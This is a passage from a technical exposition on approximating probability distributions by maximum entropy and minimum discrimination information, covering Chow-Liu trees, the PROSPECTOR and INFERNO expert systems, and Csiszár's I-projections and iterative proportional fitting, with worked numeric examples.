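The pair 1–3 adds almost nothing, since the first and third variables are independent in this P. Nearly all the structure involves three variables at once, so no set of pairs can capture it. Carcamo and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, with three variables that take the values 1 and −1 and P proportional to exp(3x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₃). With nothing stored, the error is 0.945. Storing the average of x₁x₂, which has the strongest interaction, reduces it to 0.333, and adding the average of x₂x₃ reduces it to 0.002. How well a few marginals approximate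 P therefore depends on P, and Carcamo and colleagues accept that some systems may have no useful short description.

H(P′) can be computed from the stored marginals alone, so one can rank sets of marginals without having the full table of P. Grim (1984), in *On Structural Approximating Multivariate Discrete Probability Distributions*, credits Lewis with noticing this. Evaluating one set takes little computation, but the number of possible sets grows very fast. Carcamo and colleagues suggest adding one marginal at a time, always the one that lowers the entropy most, but warn that this need not find the best set.

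### Chow and Liu's trees

Lewis compared proposed approximations but left open how to find the best set of marginals of a given size. Chow and Liu solved this for pairs, allowing each variable to depend directly on at most one other. If we draw a line between every two variables whose pair marginal we store, the lines form a tree, which connects n variables with n − 1 lines and has no loops. There are nⁿ⁻² such trees, so trying them all is impractical unless n is small.

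The entropy formula makes the search easy. The mutual information of two variables is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = H(xᵢ) + H(xⱼ) − H(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and it measures how far they are from independence. For a tree, H(P′) is the sum of the entropies of the single variables minus the mutual information of every pair in the tree. The single entropies are the same whichever tree one picks, so the tree with the largest total mutual information has the smallest error. To find it, one sorts the pairs by mutual information and accepts them in order, skipping any pair that would close a loop.

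Chow and Liu work through a distribution of four binary variables. Variables 2 and 3 have a mutual information of 0.189, and variables 1 and 2 have 0.079, so the procedure accepts both pairs. Variable 4 has 0.0051 with each of the others, so it can be joined to any of them, giving three equally good trees. Chow and Liu give the error as 0.094, compared with 0.364 when all four variables are treated as independent. Grim's recalculation gives 0.095 and 0.369, which differ by the sum of the three mutual informations, 0.273, up to rounding.

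The tree needs seven numbers, the independence approximation four, and the full table fifteen. Grim also lists an approximation by Ku and Kullback that uses all six pairs. It needs ten numbers, and its error is only 0.0098. So the pairwise distributions are enough to approximate this distribution closely, though a tree can't use all of them.

Chow and Liu then applied the method to handwritten numerals, for which nobody had the full table. Four inventory clerks in a department store had written about 19,000 numerals in the course of their work, and a scanner turned each one into 96 binary measurements. A full table for one digit would have about 8 × 10²⁸ entries, whereas a tree needs 191 numbers. They used 6,947 numerals to build a tree for each of the ten digits, and classified the other 12,000 by choosing the digit that made the measurements most probable. The error rate was 0.417 per cent,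 compared with 0.901 per cent when the measurements were treated as independent.

A third version made each measurement depend on the one before it in the list. This is also a tree and takes just as many numbers, but its error rate was 0.829 per cent, which shows that the choice of pairs matters more than the number of them. The best trees misread about 50 numerals, this arbitrary tree about 99 and the independence model about 108. All the numerals came from the same four people, so the experiment does not measure how well the trees would read anyone else's handwriting. Chow and Liu also point out that their criterion is closeness to P, not the fewest recognition errors.

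When only samples are available instead of the full table, the procedure uses observed frequencies, and Chow and Liu prove that this gives the maximum likelihood tree. If the true distribution is tree-structured, the estimate converges to it. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) also covers distributions that are not tree-structured, and compares the error of the estimated tree with that of the closest tree.

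*Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (Lynn, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to recordings of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. The neurons form about 1.1 million pairs, too many to estimate reliably from 39 minutes of video. The best tree keeps 1,484 of them. It lowers the entropy by 14.4 per cent compared with independent neurons, more than fifty times as much as a random tree does. It also predicts most of the excess of moments when many neurons fire together, but it underestimates the weak and negative correlations, which are the great majority of pairs. The tree is better than any other tree, but its distance from the true distribution is unknown because nobody knows that distribution's entropy.

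### Loops, and marginals that fit nothing

The product formula depends on how the stored groups overlap. Perez and Studený require, for any number of groups, that the groups can be ordered so that the variables each one shares with earlier groups all lie in one of those groups. The rebuilt distribution is then the product of the stored marginals divided by the product of the marginals of these overlaps, and it has all the stored marginals. A tree of pairs always satisfies the condition. The pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 fail it in any order, because the last pair shares one variable with each of the other two.

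The natural guess for such a loop is

P₁₂ P₂₃ P₁₃ / (P₁ P₂ P₃)

For the P in the tables above, this expression sums to one but does not reproduce P₁₃. It gives the outcome (0, 0) a probability of 0.267 instead of the stored 0.25. In another of Perez and Studený's examples, the total is 5/4. Rescaling fixes the total but leaves some marginals wrong.

A loop still has a maximum entropy distribution, but the factors in its product are no longer simple ratios of marginals, and one generally has to find them by iteration. D. T. Brown proposed an iterative procedure in a 1959 note extending Lewis's results and, according to Grim, showed that each step brings the approximation closer to P. Jirousek (1991), in *Solution of the Marginal Problem and Decomposable Distributions*, notes that the time and space needed for this kind of iterative fitting grow exponentially with the number of variables.

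Goldman avoids the iteration by storing larger marginals. Suppose four variables form a ring of pairs, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. If one instead stores the joint marginals of 1, 2, 3 and of 1, 3, 4, the two groups overlap only in 1 and 3, and the product formula works again. This takes eleven numbers instead of eight. Goldman points out that the added groups can contain many more variables than the original ones, so there may be too little data to estimate their marginals.

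A loop can also make the stored marginals contradictory. Perez and Studený describe three binary variables in which every pair has the same marginal, with probability 1/10 each for 00 and 11 and 2/5 each for 01 and 10. Each variable is 0 with probability 1/2 in both of its pairs, so the marginals agree wherever they overlap, but no joint distribution has all three marginals. At least two of any three binary values are equal, so the expected number of equal pairs must be at least 1, whereas these marginals make it 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

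The rescaled loop formula still produces a distribution from these marginals, but each pair in it is equal about 35 per cent of the time instead of 20. Someone who did not check the result against the inputs could miss the problem. Lewis could not run into this problem because all his marginals came from one table. When the groups satisfy the ordering condition, agreement on the overlaps guarantees that a joint distribution exists.

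### When the marginals are all there is

Lewis's argument is about a distribution that exists, and for someone who has its table, or a sample from it, P′ has a strong defence. Let Q be any other distribution that is a product of factors, each depending on one stored group. Then log Q also has the same average under P as under P′, and it follows that

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖P′) + D(P′‖Q)

So no other choice of factors comes closer to P, for every P with the stored marginals. A distribution of a different form might come closer, but the obvious alternatives don't clearly give a smaller error for the amount of numbers they store. Grim approximated the four-variable table by mixing two distributions of independent variables. This mixture takes nine numbers and has an error of 0.095, the same as the tree, which takes seven. A mixture of three such distributions takes fourteen numbers and has an error of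 0.0084, slightly lower than the error from using all six pairs, which takes ten.

Someone who has only the marginals cannot learn from Lewis's equation whether P is likely to be near P′. With Perez and Studený's P₁₂ and P₂₃, the error of P′ is zero if P is P′, and 0.659 if the first and third variables always agree. Both distributions have the stored marginals, and Lewis's equation holds for both without giving either a probability. Believing P′ therefore takes some further reason, and some reasonable principles do not always select it. Perez's "barycentre" principle picks the feasible distribution whose largest possible error is smallest, and Perez and Studený found a case with two binary variables in which it disagrees with maximum entropy.

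## Konolige 1979: revising probabilities in an expert system

Unlike Lewis, who wanted to store less of a complete distribution, the builders of expert systems in the 1970s had only some probabilities, estimated by specialists, and wanted a complete distribution to reason with. SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center wrote one such system, PROSPECTOR, to advise geologists on mineral exploration. It represented each type of ore deposit as a network of inference rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, *PROSPECTOR*, 1978). In Appendix D of the final report on SRI Project 6415 (1979), Kurt Konolige proposed that the program choose its missing probabilities by minimum information and then revise them as evidence arrived. This section takes its account of the proposal from Lemmer and Barth (1982) and Quinlan's *INFERNO* (1982), which criticise different parts of the proposal.

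### Estimates that conflict and estimates that are missing

A PROSPECTOR rule connects a piece of evidence to a conclusion and has two multipliers. The program multiplies the odds on the conclusion by the first if the evidence is true and by the second if it is false. The expert supplies both multipliers and a prior probability for every proposition. Duda, Hart and Nilsson introduced the scheme in *Subjective Bayesian Methods for Rule-Based Inference Systems* (1976). They relied on experts because there were too few statistical samples, and they modified Bayesian updating to cope with the inconsistencies that subjective statements usually contain.

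Inconsistency is hard to avoid in this scheme. For evidence E and conclusion C,

P(C) = P(C|E) P(E) + P(C|not E) P(not E)

so anyone who states P(E) and the two conditional probabilities has already settled P(C), and yet the expert states P(C) too. Quinlan reproduces a network from AL/X, a program with the same scheme that diagnosed faults on oil rigs. In this network an equipment failure near the pressure controller has a prior probability of 0.003, and a bad result from the controller's function test has 0.001. The multipliers put the probability of a failure at 0.968 after a bad result and below 0.0005 after a good one. These figures imply a prior of at most 0.0015, half the stated one. PROSPECTOR got round such clashes by interpolation. It took the conclusion's probability when the evidence is false, when the evidence is at its prior probability and when it is true, and joined these three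 points with straight lines.

The experts also left some probabilities unspecified. Suppose that 20 per cent of a clinic's patients have measles, 30 per cent have a fever and 30 per cent have a rash, and that the probability of measles is 0.6 given either sign. Lemmer and Barth point out that the probability given both signs depends on how the signs occur together. If fever and rash always occur together, the rash adds no information and the probability stays at 0.6. PROSPECTOR assumes instead that the signs are independent among patients with measles and also among patients without it. Each sign then multiplies the odds on measles by 6, so the two signs raise the odds from 0.25 to 9, a probability of 0.9.

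Quinlan criticized this assumption, citing a proof by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan that it makes the evidence irrelevant when there are three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses covering every case. But Clark Glymour found a counterexample, and *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* shows that the result fails even after special cases like his are ruled out. The assumption can still be false in a given application, but it doesn't by itself make the evidence irrelevant.

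### Choosing the missing probabilities

Konolige's method needs no such assumption. It treats the experts' priors and conditional probabilities as linear constraints on the joint distribution. According to Quinlan, Konolige argued for the feasible distribution that adds the least information about dependencies among the propositions, which is the one with maximum entropy.

In the clinic, the constraints fix the joint distribution of measles and fever and that of measles and rash. The two pairs share a variable, as in Lewis's problem, so in the maximum entropy distribution fever and rash are independent given measles and given its absence. Konolige's method therefore gives 0.9, as PROSPECTOR does.

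The two methods differ when the expert knows more. Suppose the expert adds that 28 per cent of patients have both signs, which means that the signs nearly always occur together. PROSPECTOR cannot use this fact. Konolige's method treats it as one more linear constraint, which leaves only one number free, the probability t of all three conditions together. This number must lie between 0.16 and 0.18, and entropy is greatest at t = 0.1766. The probability of measles given both signs is therefore 0.1766/0.28 = 0.63, only slightly higher than the probability given one sign, because a patient with one sign nearly always has the other.

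Quinlan called the approach powerful but objected that the chosen distribution can be wrong, and so misleading, especially when the constraints leave a wide range of possible probabilities. In the clinic example, before the expert supplies the 28 per cent figure, the probability of measles given both signs could be anything from 0.57 to 1, and the method returns 0.9 without indicating that range. Adding the figure narrows the range to 0.57 to 0.64, so any value in it, including the method's 0.63, is a safe answer. Quinlan also objected that the results depend on how one formulates the propositions, a difficulty that affects the maximum entropy rule generally.

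His remaining objection was that computation is feasible only if the problem splits into small overlapping groups of propositions. Lemmer and Barth accept this restriction, partly because an expert who judges a hypothesis from three intermediate findings, and those findings from a few observations, has no useful opinion about the direct connection between the observations and the hypothesis. They therefore keep a separate joint distribution for each group of propositions that the expert considers together.

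A system with fewer constraints than unknowns can still have no solution, because probabilities cannot be negative. Quinlan was therefore mistaken when he wrote that Konolige's system could not contain inconsistent information, since it always has fewer constraints than unknowns. For example, the three contradictory pair marginals that Perez and Studený describe impose six constraints on seven unknowns, and no distribution satisfies them.

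### Evidence that is itself uncertain

When an observation is certain, Bayes' rule updates the prior distribution of the group of propositions it belongs to. The update usually leaves other propositions in the group uncertain, and some of these also belong to the next group. For example, a laboratory test may raise the probability of fever to 0.9, and the probabilities in the group that contains measles must then be revised to agree with this value. Bayes' rule cannot make this revision because it conditions on events that have become certain.

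Lemmer and Barth ask for the new distribution that is nearest to the old one, in discrimination information, among those that agree with the news. Let x be a complete joint outcome of the group, such as measles with fever and no rash, and let y be the part of x that the news concerns, here fever and no rash. Write P for the old probabilities and P′ for the new ones. The news supplies P′(y) for every y, and the constraints are

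Σ P′(x) = P′(y), summing over every x that contains y

Lagrange's method, as for the die, attaches a multiplier λ_y to each of these. Setting the derivative with respect to P′(x) to zero gives

log(P′(x)/P(x)) + 1 = λ_y

The right-hand side depends only on y. All the outcomes that share a y therefore change by the same factor, a(y). Summing P′(x) = a(y) P(x) over them gives P′(y) = a(y) P(y), and hence

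P′(x) = P(x) P′(y) / P(y)

To see that this is a minimum, split the discrimination information into two parts:

D(P′‖P) = Σ P′(y) log(P′(y)/P(y)) + Σ P′(y) D_y

where both sums run over y, and D_y is the discrimination information between the new and old distributions of x within a given y. The news fixes the first sum. The second is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities within each y keep their old proportions, as they do under the rule.

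If one particular y becomes certain, then P′(y) = 1 and the rule reads P′(x) = P(x)/P(y), which is Bayes' rule. If none does, the probability of any proposition A becomes

P′(A) = Σ P(A|y) P′(y)

Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey. In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) state that it is valid on the condition that P′(A|y) = P(A|y) for every A and every y. For example, new evidence may change the probability of a fever, but it must not change the probability of anything else given a fever.

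When only the probability of y is revised, minimum discrimination information leaves the probabilities conditional on y unchanged, whether or not they should change. Suppose a nurse reports a probable rash, having looked for one because the patient's brother has measles. The report then bears on measles directly as well as through the rash, so P(measles|rash) should rise. A program that receives only the new probability of a rash will not change it. The rule is right if the news is about y and nothing else, and someone has to know whether it is.

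Konolige's two steps apply the same rule with different reference distributions. The first step fills in the missing probabilities with equal probabilities as the reference, and the second revises them starting from the result of the first.

### Two signs that usually occur together

The rule needs P′(y) for the joint outcomes of the signs, not just a new probability for each sign. Konolige estimated it by multiplying the separate new probabilities, and Lemmer and Barth object that this discards the prior distribution's information about correlation. His rule gives the minimum information result only if the events in question are independent.

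In the clinic, the two signs have prior joint probabilities of 0.28 for both, 0.02 for fever alone, 0.02 for rash alone and 0.68 for neither. Suppose new evidence raises each sign from 0.3 to 0.9. Konolige's product gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for both. The alternative is to fix only the two marginals at 0.9 and minimise discrimination information from the prior. The solution multiplies each prior probability by one factor for fever and one for rash, and these factors cancel in the odds ratio

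P(both) P(neither) / (P(fever only) P(rash only)) = 0.28 × 0.68 / (0.02 × 0.02) = 476

so the ratio stays at 476. Let v be the new probability of fever alone, which by symmetry is also that of rash alone. Both signs then have probability 0.9 − v and neither has 0.1 − v, and

(0.9 − v)(0.1 − v) = 476 v², or 475v² + v − 0.09 = 0

The positive root is v = 0.0128, and the probability of both signs is 0.887.

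| | Both | Fever only | Rash only | Neither | D from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Konolige's product | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.089 |
| Marginals fixed, D minimised | 0.887 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.087 | 0.833 |

The two rules disagree most about the probability that a patient has just one sign, which was 0.04 in the prior. Konolige's product raises it to 0.18, although nothing in the evidence suggests that the signs have become less closely associated, whereas minimum discrimination information lowers it to 0.026. The effect on the diagnosis is smaller. With the fuller table, which includes the 28 per cent, the probability of measles is 0.63 given both signs, 0.17 given one and 0.02 given neither. Jeffrey's rule then gives a probability of measles of 0.54 from the product and 0.57 from minimum discrimination information.

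A program can find the minimum by applying Jeffrey's rule to one sign at a time. If it sets fever to 0.9 and then rash to 0.9, the second step raises the probability of fever to 0.935. Repeating the two steps brings the distribution closer to the solution each time. A single pass gives an answer that depends on which sign came first.

Bayes' rule also gives a good argument for 0.887, without using the concept of information. Suppose a thermometer reading is r times as probable with a fever as without one, a photograph is r times as probable with a rash as without one, and the reading depends only on fever and the photograph only on rash. Bayes' rule then multiplies the four prior probabilities by r², r, r and 1 and rescales them. With r = 4.97, each sign ends up with probability 0.9, and the probability of having both is 0.887. Minimum discrimination information therefore agrees with Bayes'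 rule whenever each piece of evidence bears on only one sign.

However, the agreement depends on what 0.9 means. If each reading alone would raise the probability of its own sign to 0.9, then r is 21, and the two readings together raise each probability to 0.991, because in this clinic a fever is strong evidence of a rash. Fixing both marginals at 0.9 in that case discards most of the support the signs give each other. The rule is correct for probabilities that already take all the evidence into account, but an expert system that asks its user about one sign at a time may not be collecting such probabilities.

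### PROSPECTOR compared with minimum cross-entropy

In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (2013), written at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues measured how far PROSPECTOR's shortcuts stray from minimum discrimination information, which they call minimum cross-entropy. They used the smallest networks that need both kinds of step, with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They randomly generated 800 complete joint probability tables, half of which had independent pieces of evidence.

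They kept only tables in which the conclusion was most probable with both pieces of evidence true and least probable with both false, or the reverse. This left 139, of which 66 had independent evidence. In many of the excluded tables, either piece of evidence supported the conclusion but the two together counted against it, and PROSPECTOR's error often exceeded 0.5. They gave each of the 139 remaining networks 25 sets of new evidence, with each piece set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, for 3,475 cases in all. They also calculated PROSPECTOR's inputs from the tables, so no expert's misjudgment contributed to the errors.

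| Evidence | Networks | Average error | Average of each network's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Associated | 73 | 0.022 | 0.083 |

PROSPECTOR also had rules for conclusions that need all of their evidence and for conclusions that need only one piece of it, but the rule that treats each piece of evidence separately was the most accurate in 119 of the 139 networks. The errors grew as the evidence became stronger. Yadrick and colleagues remark that the program was most accurate when the evidence hardly mattered, and that the cases it handled worst are probably the ones people would build such a system for.

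One of their examples, with rare and strong evidence, shows how large the error can be. Two independent signs have prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and the conclusion has a prior of 0.05. The conclusion's probability is 0.60 given one sign, 0.70 given the other and 0.95 given both. If both signs are certain, PROSPECTOR's formulas give 0.985 instead of 0.95. If each sign has probability 0.5, they give 0.84, while minimum cross-entropy gives 0.57. The main cause is the interpolation, which turns each half-confirmed sign into a sizeable multiplier. The program then combines the two multipliers as if both signs were fully present.

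Yadrick and colleagues call the minimum cross-entropy results "the statistically correct answers, under the principles of entropy theory". In four of the 25 settings both pieces of evidence are certain, and the answer is indisputably correct because it is Bayes' rule applied to a known table. In the other 21 it is correct only if the new information concerns the evidence alone and the new probabilities are final. The small average errors show that PROSPECTOR often approximates minimum cross-entropy well, but they can't show that the method is right, because the experiment uses it as the standard. The experiment also doesn't test Konolige's first step, filling in an incomplete table, because every table was complete.

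### Bounds instead of a distribution

Quinlan, at the RAND Corporation, took the opposite approach and did not choose a joint distribution. His program INFERNO stores a lower bound on the probability that each proposition is true and another on the probability that it is false. Rules pass these bounds through the network in every direction, including from hypotheses back to evidence.

Each of the two signs has probability 0.9 and so is absent with probability 0.1. At least one is therefore absent with probability at most 0.2, and both are present with probability at least 0.8. The probability of both cannot exceed 0.9, the probability of each sign alone. INFERNO reports the range from 0.8 to 0.9, which contains both Konolige's product, 0.81, and the 0.887 of minimum discrimination information. INFERNO uses information from the prior table only if someone states it as a rule. For example,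 someone can add the rule that a patient with a fever also has a rash at least 93 per cent of the time, which was true in the clinic before the evidence came in. The lower bound then rises to 0.84, which excludes Konolige's product.

INFERNO's bounds can be wide. Given a 0.9 probability of fever, and the probabilities of measles with and without a fever, it bounds the probability of measles only between 0.54 and 0.90. Minimum discrimination information gives 0.543, almost at the bottom of this range. A doctor deciding whether to isolate the patient may find the range useless, or may be glad to know that the data don't justify a narrower one.

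INFERNO also detects a contradiction when the two lower bounds for a proposition add up to more than one. Quinlan ran the oil-rig network on a published case in which a pressure vessel had shut down, a chart indicated high pressure and the function test of the controller had found almost nothing wrong. AL/X, which used PROSPECTOR's kind of updating, accepted any combination of inputs and produced its diagnosis without a warning. INFERNO reported that the inputs could not all be true and listed repairs in order of how much they changed the data. The smallest was to raise the probability of a bad test result from 0 to 0.204. With that change, INFERNO gave a probability between 0.80 and 0.88 that a closed inlet valve had caused the shutdown. AL/X had given 0.91, so both programs pointed to the same fault.

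Quinlan's guarantee that the bounds are correct assumes that a statement such as "measles has probability at least 0.6 given fever" still holds after all the evidence is in. If a patient certainly has a fever and a blood test then rules out measles, a Bayesian program lowers the probability of measles to zero, whereas INFERNO reports a contradiction. Quinlan acknowledges that the two approaches rest on different models of the world. He tried INFERNO on carburettor faults, transport planning and several of PROSPECTOR's own networks, and found it relatively weak only at judging an opponent's poker hand, where one can calculate some of the prior probabilities but INFERNO does not use them.

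## Csiszár 1975: projecting onto a set of distributions

Lagrange's method found the solutions for the die and the clinic, but it gives little information about the other feasible distributions. Csiszár reaches the same solutions without multipliers by treating discrimination information as a squared distance. This yields a relation that holds for every feasible distribution and explains why the error in Lewis's problem is a difference of entropies. Csiszár also uses the relation to prove that setting fever to 0.9, then rash, then fever again, and so on, leads to the right table. He uses D simply as a measure of how much two distributions differ, setting aside its meaning in information theory, and does not argue that anyone ought to minimise it.

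Let R be the reference distribution and C a convex set of distributions, such as all those that satisfy some linear constraints. The I-projection of R on C is the member Q of C with the smallest D(Q‖R). When R is the uniform distribution u, Q is the maximum entropy distribution in C. P stands for any other member of C.

### Why a nearest distribution exists

For two points A and B in the plane, with midpoint M, and any third point R,

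|AR|² + |BR|² = 2|MR|² + |AM|² + |BM|²

This is the parallelogram law, and D obeys the same law. If M is the equal mixture of P and P′, then

D(P‖R) + D(P′‖R) = 2D(M‖R) + D(P‖M) + D(P′‖M)

The identity follows from writing log(P/R) as log(P/M) + log(M/R), and likewise for P′. Averaged under P and P′ respectively, the first terms give D(P‖M) and D(P′‖M). The averages of the second terms add up to Σ (P + P′) log(M/R), which is 2D(M‖R) because P + P′ = 2M. In the three-outcome example with a mean of 2.3, suppose P and P′ are the two ends of the feasible segment, (0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.35, 0, 0.65), and R = u. The left side is 0.488 + 0.451 = 0.939, and the right side is 0.145 + 0.347 + 0.446 = 0.938, which agrees up to rounding.

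Some sequence in C has members whose D from R approaches the lowest possible value, d. The midpoint M of any two members is also in C, since C is convex, so D(M‖R) is at least d. For two members far along the sequence, the left side of the law is close to 2d and 2D(M‖R) is at least 2d, so the last two terms are close to 0. Both members are then close to M, and hence to each other, because the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions is at most the square root of 2D, the bound already used for Newton's method. The sequence therefore converges, and if C contains the limits of its sequences, this limit is the projection. The projection is unique, because by the law the midpoint of two different projections would have a smaller D from R.

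Unlike the short proof for finitely many outcomes, Csiszár's also works for infinitely many, where C may not contain its limits. For example, let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and so on, let R give outcome k a probability proportional to 1/k³, and let C be the set of distributions with mean 2. The mean of R is about 1.37. Mixing R with a probability of 0.00063 on outcome 1,000 raises the mean to 2 and gives a D from R of 0.0079. Using outcome 1,000,000 instead takes a far smaller probability and gives a D of 0.000017. D can be made as close to zero as one likes, but only R has D = 0 and its mean is not 2, so no distribution in C is nearest to R.

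Csiszár rules this case out by requiring that the multipliers for which Z is finite form an open set. Here Z is finite only for λ ≤ 0, so the set includes its endpoint and is not open. Topsøe in 1979 and Csiszár in 1984 proposed a "generalized" projection for such cases, and *Strong duality for the GROW criterion* (2026) uses it in hypothesis testing. The generalized projection is the only Q for which D(P‖R) is at least D(P‖Q) + d for every P in C, where d is the infimum of D(P‖R) over C. In the example it is R, which does not satisfy the constraint. When the constrained quantity is unbounded, it is therefore worth checking that the maximum entropy answer has the required mean.

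### An inequality, and a Pythagorean theorem

Suppose Q is the projection of R, and move a small fraction of the way from Q towards P. At the start, D from R changes at the rate

Σ P log(Q/R) − D(Q‖R)

This rate cannot be negative, or some mixture of P and Q would be nearer to R than Q is. Since log(P/R) = log(P/Q) + log(Q/R), the sum equals D(P‖R) − D(P‖Q). Hence

D(P‖R) ≥ D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) for every P in C

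Conversely, a member Q that satisfies this inequality for every P must be the projection, because D(P‖Q) is never negative. In plane geometry, it means that the angle at Q is at least 90 degrees.

Equality holds if one can go from P through Q and a little way beyond without leaving C. Moving back from Q, away from P, cannot reduce D either, so the rate must be exactly zero. With linear constraints on finitely many outcomes there is always room to do this. The linear equations hold along the whole line through P and Q, and Q gives positive probability to every outcome that P does, so a small step beyond Q makes nothing negative. The result is a Pythagorean theorem:

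D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R)

For the mean of 2.3, with R = u, P = (0, 0.7, 0.3) and Q = (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), the identity D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) gives 0.488 = 0.419 + 0.069. When R is u, the constant log n cancels and D(P‖Q) = H(Q) − H(P). Lewis found this equation for marginals, and here it holds for every linear constraint.

An inequality constraint can make the angle wider. Suppose the mean must be at least 2.3. The projection of u is the same Q, but the feasible set now includes P = (0, 0, 1), for which D(P‖u) is 1.099 while the right-hand side is only 0.704 + 0.069 = 0.772. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a formula for the gap. If Q has the exponential form with multiplier λ, then for any P

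D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) + λ × (mean of P − mean of Q)

The last term is 0.466 × 0.7 = 0.326, which accounts for the difference. This term is zero when P has the required mean, so the Pythagorean theorem follows without calculus or multiplier equations. This is the shortest proof that the exponential distribution is the projection, if we already know that a member of the family has the required mean. Csiszár's argument assumes nothing about the form of Q.

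Another consequence is that constraints can be applied one at a time. If C₁ is a smaller convex set inside C, and the equality holds on C, then projecting R on C and then projecting the result on C₁ gives the same distribution as projecting R directly on C₁. For example, one may first learn that a die has a mean of 4.5 and later that it also shows a six one time in six. D is 0.178 for the first step and 0.150 for the second, and their sum, 0.328, is the D from equal probabilities to the final distribution.

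Csiszár warns that the analogy with ordinary geometry has limits. In the plane, if Q is the nearest point to R, every point on the segment from R to Q also has Q as its nearest point, but this can fail with D. In the three-outcome example, the equal mixture of u and Q projects to (0.197, 0.305, 0.497), which is slightly different from Q.

### The exponential form and the outcomes with zero probability

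Csiszár's Theorem 3.1 describes the projection for any collection of linear constraints, even an infinite one. If a projection Q exists, then Q = c × R × exp(g) except on a set N of outcomes, where Q is zero. Every feasible P with finite D(P‖R) also gives N probability zero. The function g is a weighted sum of the constraint functions or a limit of such sums. Conversely, if a feasible Q has this form everywhere and g is a weighted sum rather than a limit of such sums, then Q is the projection and the Pythagorean theorem holds.

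The set N accounts for the cases in which Lagrange's equations have no solution. If the mean is 2.3 and outcome 2 is also known to have probability 0.7, the only possible distribution is (0, 0.7, 0.3). No finite multipliers give outcome 1 a probability of zero, so N consists of outcome 1 and the exponential form applies to the other two. Csiszár and Matúš (2003), in *Information Projections Revisited*, treat such boundary cases by extending the exponential family. For a die with a known mean, the extension adds the dice that always show a one or always show a six. Csiszár and Matúš (2005), in *Closures of Exponential Families*, use the same idea to describe all the limits of a family.

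With finitely many constraints, or with given marginals, the two halves of the theorem meet, and Q is the projection exactly when it has the stated form. With infinitely many constraints they can come apart, as Csiszár shows with a number between 0 and 1 as the outcome. Let Q be the uniform distribution on this interval. Let every constraint function fₙ be 0 above 1/4, be close to 1 below 1/4, and have a narrow spike next to 0, with an expected value of exactly 1/4 under Q. For n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, one can take

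fₙ(x) = 1 + (√n + 1)/4 for x below 1/(4n), and 1 − 1/(4(√n − 1)) from there to 1/4

As n grows, the spike narrows and its contribution under Q goes to zero. But a feasible distribution P can put enough probability near 0 that the spike always contributes about 1/20. Csiszár's P has density 1/(5√x) up to 1/4, 0 from 1/4 to 3/5, and 2 above 3/5. Every fₙ has expected value 1/4 under P too. The limiting function, which is 1 below 1/4 and 0 above, has expected value 1/4 under Q but only 1/5 under P.

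If R is chosen so that Q is proportional to R × exp(−limit), then Q is the projection of R, but the Pythagorean theorem fails. D(P‖R) is 0.729, while D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) is 0.679. If the sign in the exponent is reversed, Q has the form that the first half of the theorem requires but is not the projection. Neither failure can occur when the list of facts is finite, as it is in all the examples so far.

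### Fitting a table by repeated projection

Statisticians often have a table of joint probabilities whose row and column totals are out of date. Iterative proportional fitting, which Csiszár traces to Kruithof (1937) and to Deming and Stephan (1940), multiplies each row by the factor that gives it the right total, then does the same for the columns. This makes the row totals slightly wrong again, so the procedure repeats both steps. Ireland and Kullback pointed out in 1968 that each step is an I-projection onto the set of tables with the right row totals, or with the right column totals. Each step is also an application of Jeffrey's rule, which the clinic applied to one sign at a time.

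One example is fitting a table with 0.4 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.4 in the bottom row to row totals of 0.7 and 0.3 and column totals of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | D from the previous table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | |
| Rows | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.0823 |
| Columns | 0.542 | 0.147 | 0.058 | 0.253 | 0.0008 |
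| Rows | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.0003 |
| Columns | 0.545 | 0.152 | 0.055 | 0.248 | 0.0001 |
| Limit | 0.546 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.246 | |

Every step keeps the odds ratio at 16, so we can find the limit by solving a quadratic equation, as in the clinic. The D of the limit from the starting table is 0.0835, which is also the sum of the D values of the individual steps.

That sum is the key to Csiszár's convergence proof. Call the successive tables Q₀ = R, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and let P be any table that satisfies all the constraints. P belongs to each of the sets on which the procedure projects, so the Pythagorean theorem applies at every step:

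D(P‖Qₙ₋₁) = D(P‖Qₙ) + D(Qₙ‖Qₙ₋₁)

Adding up the first N of these equations gives

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q_N) + the sum of the first N step sizes D(Qₙ‖Qₙ₋₁)

The left side is a fixed finite number, so the step sizes must shrink to zero. Because there are finitely many outcomes, some subsequence of the tables converges to a limit Q*. The tables just after those in the subsequence also converge to Q*, because the steps shrink to zero. The tables satisfy the constraints in rotation, so Q* satisfies them all and can be used as P. Then D(Q*‖Qₙ) never increases, and it goes to zero along the subsequence, so it goes to zero along the whole sequence, which therefore converges to Q*. It follows that the step sizes add up to D(Q*‖R). Putting this into the last equation gives D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q*) + D(Q*‖R) for every feasible P, so Q* is the projection.

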